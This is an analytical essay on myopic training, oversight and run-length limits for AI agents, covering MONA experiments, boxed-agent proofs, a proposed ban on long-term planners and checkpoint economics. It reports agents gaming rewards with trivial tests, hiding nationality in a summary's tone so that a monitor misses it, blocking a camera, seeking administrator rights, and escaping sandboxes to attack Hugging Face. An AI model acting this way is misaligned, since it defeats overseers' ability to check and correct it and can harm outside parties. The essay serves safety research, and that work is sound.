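Developers can do this with existing RL software by cutting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adding the forecasts to the rewards and running the usual update. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the forecasts equal the rewards an expert would go on to earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert on average. It can do better than an imitator because it takes the action with the highest forecast, which may differ from the expert's choice.

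### The three experiments

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on tasks with two steps. In one, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI rater scored the tests for correctness, and the code earned a reward based on the share of the agent's own tests it passed. Both training methods used the same rewards.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code did sort the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA agents earned less measured reward on average but did better on hidden tests.

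The other language-model experiment was about hidden reasoning. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent received a reward of +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

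Agents trained with ordinary RL beat this ceiling, while MONA agents roughly reached it. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none from either group. The ordinary RL agents had learned to describe English applicants, whose applications were rejected in the data, in a more negative tone than Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' nationality, these agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' did not.

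The agent hid the information even without a penalty for mentioning it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still used tone. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original study's released data and adds a version in which a small model trained on examples made the forecasts.

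| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts | 0% | 11.9% |

The perfect forecasts came from a policy that already did the task properly, which an overseer would not have for a difficult new task. The learned forecasts are more realistic, but Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. It failed at the task in most attempts, so it may have done no hacking only because it had learned so little.

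Another test on the grid is more encouraging. Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to push in one box instead. MONA can therefore correct an agent that has already learned a hack, as well as keep one from discovering it, at least when the forecasts are perfect.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards can stop a hack that ordinary RL teaches, because the comparison held the rewards constant. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that takes 10,000 actions on a company's servers. The result also depends on the overseer having some useful preferences. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since these were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the AI rater probably also preferred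 more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

### What the overseer has to foresee

A developer might want to improve the forecasts by checking what happens next. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task from the agent's summary, and used the copy's score as the forecast. The hack came back because the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which affected the copy's decisions. If an overseer watches the whole task and rewards each step according to the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary RL.

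The forecast therefore has to come from the overseer's own understanding, which also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low forecast, so MONA would have discouraged it. In the shop, the report might be empty because of a clock setting on another machine. If the overseer saw no connection between the clock and the report, training would discourage the agent from checking the clock.

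The agent could explain each step before the overseer judges it. This would help the overseer recognize some good steps it would otherwise miss, but it would also reward persuasive but false explanations. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA gives up some unfamiliar good strategies along with the harmful ones. In January 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems still posed limited risks.

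Developers can also set a horizon between one step and the whole task. They count the rewards of the next M steps in full, ignore later rewards, and add the overseer's forecast of what follows. With M = 50, the rewards inside the horizon would not justify the earlier 20-step detour to gain administrator rights, which raises total reward only after more than 100 steps. On the grid, longer horizons generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. Hacks that needed more boxes to block the camera appeared only at longer horizons. Nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest serious hack in a real task would take, so a developer would have to base M on a low estimate.

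Even then, the overseer could approve the detour if they thought administrator rights would be useful later. This is one form of an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An overseer who approves a step because of where it seems to lead is rewarding the agent for long-term planning. In Ngo's example, as Filan recounts it, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer judges the opening paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the overseer imagines a bestseller but doesn't realize it will be propaganda for AI, the approval reinforces the first step of a harmful plan.

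Ngo is right that MONA doesn't produce an agent that behaves short-sightedly. It isn't meant to, because an agent that never prepared for later steps would be useless on a long task. MONA changes where the foresight comes from. Ordinary RL can reinforce any plan that works, including one that no person understands, while MONA reinforces plans that look good to the overseer. That is a real restriction, but it offers little protection against plans for gaining power that sound reasonable, and a request for broader access "to avoid delays" often sounds reasonable.

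A run of 10,000 steps would also need 10,000 forecasts from the overseer, and training needs many runs, so most overseers would have to be AI models. In his Center for AI Policy interview, Michael Cohen argued that RL agents make poor overseers of stronger RL agents, because a sufficiently capable agent could take control of the whole system and give its overseers the maximum reward, which is more than people could offer them. He thought models that imitate people would be safer overseers.

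### The boxed agent

Cohen had earlier looked for a design in which an agent could plan freely but would have no use for power over the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

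The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward. A plan to take over the world's computers would therefore take effect too late to increase it. Unlike an agent trained with MONA, this one may plan across the whole episode, because the room limits what its plans can affect.

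In the shop, the agent could examine a copy of the report program and its log, then tell the operator how to repair the program. It could not try the repair on the live server and watch the result. Cohen acknowledges that this delay would be inconvenient for some uses. The delay also rules out most of the work companies now give to long-running agents.

The proof that such an agent becomes "unambitious" requires more than a secure room, because the agent could mistake where its reward comes from, as in Cohen's later argument about tampering. If it believed that its reward was the number stored in the computer's memory, and not the number the operator types, it might try to trick the operator into having someone outside alter that memory after the episode. The attempt could still do harm even though the agent's belief was false.

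Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent distrust explanations that need a lot of memory to predict what happens within an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, needing three more units cuts the starting weight by a factor of 1,000. Their result then depends on these assumptions:

- The agent's list of possible explanations includes the true one. To satisfy this, the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which no computer could do.
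- Every sufficiently accurate explanation in which the agent can gain reward by way of the outside world needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible, since such an explanation has to keep track of more things, but nobody has proved it.
- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody tampers with the computer.

Even under these assumptions, the guarantee holds only in the long run. As β gets closer to 0, the probability that the agent will eventually use only harmless explanations approaches 1, but the theorem doesn't limit how many episodes this takes. The agent can still deceive the operator with a convincing wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistake and try again. That reasoning applies better to a research idea that someone can test than to a repair that deletes the customer records.

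The proof is therefore most useful for explaining what would make a short horizon safe. The episode has to end, its effects have to stay contained until the rewards are final, and the agent has to believe that the effects will stay contained. The effects of OpenAI's July agents were not contained, since the agents could reach the internet and leave notes for later agents.

### Incentives that return from outside the update

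A developer can set γ to 0 and still get an agent that acts to increase later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But with γ = 0 the next reward doesn't count, so a truly myopic learner should defect.

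Learners trained with a plain version of REINFORCE almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread through the group. Each learner's update was still myopic, but learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when the method compared scores, so they were more likely to be copied. The effect was stronger in larger groups and with more frequent replacement.

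Q-learning, another standard RL method, went wrong without any such selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. When a learner usually cooperates, most of its cooperative actions come right after another cooperative action, which raises the reward. The learner then credits the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Similar selection could happen with language-model agents. Training gave the support-ticket agent described earlier no reason to flatter a manager, because it scored each ticket separately. But suppose the developer trains eight versions and keeps the one with the highest customer satisfaction after a month. If one version happens to do small favours that raise satisfaction weeks later, the developer is more likely to keep it. This selection pressure is weak if it happens once, since picking one version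 out of eight conveys only three bits of information, whereas an RL run makes thousands of updates. It grows if the developer repeats the process for every release.

In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made recommendations more accurate, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Changing what people want to read is one way to make their clicks easier to predict. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

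Myopic training also can't remove goals that a model acquired in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent will never carry one out. A model that picked up long-term aims from human text could keep them through training that never rewarded them, as long as they didn't lower its score on individual steps. Hacker-Opus, which showed no sign of seeking rewards beyond its episode, is evidence that this doesn't always happen.

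### Banning long-term planners

In 2024, Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed banning sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs), arguing that no training method can yet be trusted to keep them safe. Cohen accepts that some LTPAs would be harmless or even wonderful, but he says nobody knows how to identify or build those.

In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen explained how a regulator could identify the banned systems. It would first list abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure. It would then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce an agent with those abilities. Developers would not be allowed to use that much computing power to train an agent to pursue long-term goals as competently as possible. Smaller systems would be exempt. Models that only imitate people would also be exempt, because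 he expects even a very good imitator to act about as competently as a person.

Cohen called computing power a crude measure and did not settle on a threshold. For other countries, he suggested either restricting access to the necessary resources or signing treaties with ways to check compliance. If a full ban proved politically impossible, export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests could help in the meantime. He expected the ban to cover some harmless systems and thought people should accept this until research allows a narrower one.

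That boundary is hard to draw for current agents, because companies now use far more RL than they did when Cohen described language models as mainly imitators. He also doesn't specify how long a "long time horizon" is in his definition of an LTPA. A regulator could inspect the length of training episodes and the discount factor much more easily than an agent's goals, but a developer could comply with limits on both and still choose between versions of an agent by their results over months. Agents trained with MONA would also be hard to classify, because the training optimizes only one step ahead but the overseer rewards good long-term plans.

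Cohen said that academics were very divided about the danger, and that those who disagreed mostly said either that speculation was not their job or that they were more worried about a different problem. He objected that neither reply shows a flaw in his argument. That is fair, but there are better replies, including that trained agents may not pursue reward at all and Rohin Shah's argument from short training. If Shah is right, the ban would forbid many useful agents to prevent a kind of goal that their training rarely produces.

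The agents in the July attack were pursuing a goal only days away, so a ban that defined "long" as years would not have covered them. Defining it as days would also cover much of what AI companies now sell.

### AI that does not act

Bengio has proposed a different kind of system, which he calls Scientist AI. It would have no goals in the world and would take no actions. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions in terms of probabilities. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

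If asked about the empty sales report, such a system might give an 80% probability that the database login has failed and a 2% probability that a certain repair would damage the records. The owner would then decide what to do. This removes the planning horizon instead of shortening it, as long as training the system to predict accurately doesn't teach it to influence what it predicts. Krueger's news service shows why that condition matters, because its recommender was only supposed to predict clicks.

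A company that wants work done without a person deciding each step still needs an agent. For that case, Bengio suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. The threshold would have to be very low for long runs. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a 0.1% chance of harm, an agent that took 10,000 actions just under that limit would cause about ten harmful events. The guardrail would also have to detect harm that builds up over several actions, so it would need to understand long-term plans even though it made none of its own.

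## What the limits cost

Limits on agents can hurt a company in four ways. People have to spend time on reviews, some work can't be split into parts that anyone can review, some results need longer runs than a limit allows, and competitors without limits may get ahead. A limit can also save money, because it stops an agent from building on a mistake for days. Whether it saves more than it costs depends mostly on how often the agent fails and how expensive each review is.

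### When checkpoints pay for themselves

Suppose the shop's agent has a 40-hour task, such as rebuilding the whole reporting system, and an even chance of completing it. Under the half-life model, in which the risk of failure is constant, its chance of completing any eight-hour segment is

2^(−8/40) = 0.87

The owner can review the work once at the end or after every eight hours, and the agent repeats whatever failed. With a review every eight hours, the five segments take 5/0.87 = 5.7 attempts on average, or about 46 agent hours and 5.7 reviews. With a single review at the end, the agent needs two attempts at the whole task on average, or 80 agent hours and two reviews.

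The checkpoints save 34 agent hours and add 3.7 reviews, so they save money if a review costs less than about nine agent hours. If an agent hour costs $20 and an hour of the owner's time costs $100, they save money as long as each review takes less than 1 hour 49 minutes. This assumes that reviewing eight hours of work takes as long as reviewing 40. If review time is proportional to the amount of work, the checkpoints also save review time, because the owner checks 46 hours of work instead of 80.

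The example also depends on these assumptions:

- The task divides cleanly into five equal parts, and the agent can restart from the last sound one.
- An agent hour covers an hour of the task, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.
- Each retry has a fresh chance of success.
- The reviewer notices every failure, and no failure does damage outside the task.

Checkpoints save less time if the agent is fast. An agent that works ten times faster finishes one attempt in four hours, and checkpoints save it only 3.4 hours, so a review must take up less than 55 minutes of agent time. The time saved also depends on how capable the agent is.

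| Agent's 50% horizon | One review at the end | Five segments | Checkpoints pay if a review costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 640 agent hours, 16 reviews | 70 agent hours, 8.7 reviews | any amount |
| 40 hours | 80 agent hours, 2 reviews | 46 agent hours, 5.7 reviews | 9 agent hours |
| 400 hours | 43 agent hours, 1.1 reviews | 41 agent hours, 5.1 reviews | 35 minutes of agent time |

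Frequent checkpoints are therefore well worthwhile for a weak agent but mostly overhead for one that rarely fails. The owner can also choose fewer checkpoints. When a review takes nine agent hours, a run split into five segments uses about as many agent hours in total as an uninterrupted run, but a single checkpoint halfway still cuts the total by 16%.

The result doesn't depend heavily on the half-life model, which may be wrong. If the risk falls as a task goes on, as it does in the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and each segment behaves like a separate eight-hour task, the agent completes a segment 77% of the time. The work then takes 52 agent hours and 6.5 reviews, and a review has to cost less than about six agent hours. Retries are a bigger problem, because METR's agents often failed repeatedly at the same task. Checkpoints can't get an agent through a segment it will never complete, but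 they reveal the problem after 16 hours of trying instead of 80.

If reviewers catch only 70% of failed segments, an accepted segment is sound with probability 0.87/(0.87 + 0.3 × 0.13) = 0.957, and all five are sound about 80% of the time. Work accepted after a single final review with the same catch rate is sound 77% of the time, so here the checkpoints save many agent hours but hardly improve the result.

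### Review time

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If researchers had to review each eight hours of agent work, half-hour reviews would take up about a fifth of the average researcher's day, and two-hour reviews would take up more than three quarters. Heavy users would run out of time for reviews first. The median researcher used just over $600 of computing a day, while one in ten used more than $7,000.

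Automatic monitoring saves people's time but uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. In the example with checkpoints, this raises the total from 46 to 55 agent hours, still well below 80. Staff must still respond to top-priority alerts. They have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

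### Work that doesn't divide

Some work is too large or too interconnected for a person to review in parts. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which passed 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take one person about four years of full-time work.

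Independent mathematicians confirmed the Lean proof with several checking programs by the next day. Where such programs exist, a checkpoint takes hardly any human time. But a proof checker examines only the proof, so it would not detect that an agent had broken into someone else's server for extra computing power.

Most office work has no such checker, and parts that look sound may not work together, as with the programs that passed every single-feature test but failed the combined tests. If the agent in the 40-hour example had to start again whenever its five approved segments didn't fit together, checkpoints would still save agent time unless this happened more than 43% of the time. They save less if the reviewer has to read all the earlier segments to understand the latest one.

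### Results given up

In September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*. This was apparently the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Williams says OpenAI solved it that month. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes how the agents built on earlier human research and how people disputed who deserved the credit.

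If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, reviewing each one every eight hours would have taken 110,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is about nine years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing the whole group's progress every eight hours would have taken only 11 reviews, though each would have been much harder. If agents can continue after a review, the limit delays such a result but doesn't prevent it, unless nobody has the resources to do the reviews.

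Many other results need much less time. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, most of which came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. An eight-hour limit might therefore have prevented few of them. However, some runs may have been much longer than average, and computing hours can differ from elapsed time.

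Long runs on open problems also recreate the conditions of July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that agents then had plenty of time for tasks that might be impossible. In October, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and more than 3,600 attempts ended without a published result. Nobody can tell in advance which problems are impossible and which are only hard, so a time limit strict enough to keep agents from acting desperately on the impossible ones will also cut off some attempts that would have succeeded.

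### Ground lost to competitors

Pauses in training are the best evidence of what developers have been willing to give up for caution, although they differ from limits on how long a finished agent may run.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that its agents used to run programs during training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI attributed "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security requirements.

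On 7 August, signs that the Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking led to further restrictions. Over the following week, the use of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for Astra-class models in RL fell another 59.2%. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Total RL computing therefore hardly changed, but the work on smaller models may not have made up for the computing time that the most capable models lost.

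OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect later ones. The company had commercial reasons to hurry, since its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's explanation for the pause, and some online commenters suspected that a company might cite safety to hide a training run that was going badly.

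At least one rival slowed down too. Anthropic paused some of its own RL soon afterwards, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training had resumed by late October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

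Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model to improve the next ones.

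METR's figures give a rough upper estimate of how much progress such delays prevent. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave a company's models with time horizons about 9% shorter than they would otherwise have been, and stopping for six weeks would leave them about 23% shorter. The real losses were probably smaller because other research continued.

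A company that accepts such losses alone may not make the world safer. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory pausing by itself would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, and proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together under conditions that others can verify. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves at all, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

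Competition should do little harm to checkpoints that save a company more than they cost, since dropping them would waste its own agents' time. It gives companies more reason to drop checkpoints that mainly protect other people. The 40-hour example counts only the owner's costs, so an owner who followed it would review too rarely if failures could harm outsiders. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the July attack. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 40,000 to 150,000 hours of review, or at least an hour for each of 40,000 agents. The estimate doesn't include what the attack cost Hugging Face.

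### When a limit makes agents less safe

Frequent reviews can make people less careful. If a tired reviewer catches 30% of failed segments in the 40-hour example, the finished work is sound 61% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody reviews it. One attentive review at the end that catches 90% of failures would raise this to 91%. Asking for five reviews can be worse than asking for one if it leads a careful reviewer to start approving work without checking it. The owner may also trust the work more because someone has approved it five times.

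A strict limit can push work towards less careful developers. Suppose it halves one company's incident rate, while a competitor's rate is three times the company's original rate. The total number of incidents then rises if more than a fifth of the work moves to the competitor. How much work would move is unknown. OpenAI's shift of computing power away from Astra shows how quickly work can move within a company, but that computing power went to models with weaker hacking abilities, which was probably an improvement.

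Developers who keep runs short also get less practice overseeing long ones. The sandbox escape and the growth of the July message board each took at most a few hours, so people could have discovered both under an eight-hour limit. But some failures appear only in longer runs, such as an agent losing an instruction after its thirtieth summary. Developers can reduce this problem by raising the limit gradually and watching a few runs closely at each new length, as long as a failure in those runs can't do serious damage.

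### Learning from deployment or waiting

Supporters of iterative deployment want developers to release agents in stages, monitor them and fix what goes wrong. In July, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, since earlier tests had missed the failures of its long-running model. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against dangerous AI.

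Those who favour restraint worry that a later failure may do too much damage for anyone to learn from it in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about such failures.

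In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a halt to development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Pachocki also supports some restraint, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any leading RL run. Cohen and colleagues would go much further and ban sufficiently capable long-term planners. Their argument about tests implies that a series of successful releases is little evidence that the next one will be safe.

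The two approaches differ mainly on whether developers will notice early failures and still be able to correct them. OpenAI published its argument for iterative deployment on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That attack came from a test with the usual safeguards switched off, so it was not a fair trial of careful, gradual release. But OpenAI had missed warnings since May, and iterative deployment relies on developers recognising failures so that they can learn from them.

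Waiting helps only if developers use the time well. During its autumn pause, OpenAI rebuilt its training environments to work offline and had its strongest models attack them before training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI needed very capable models to find these weaknesses, so a company that had waited to build such models could not have run the same tests.
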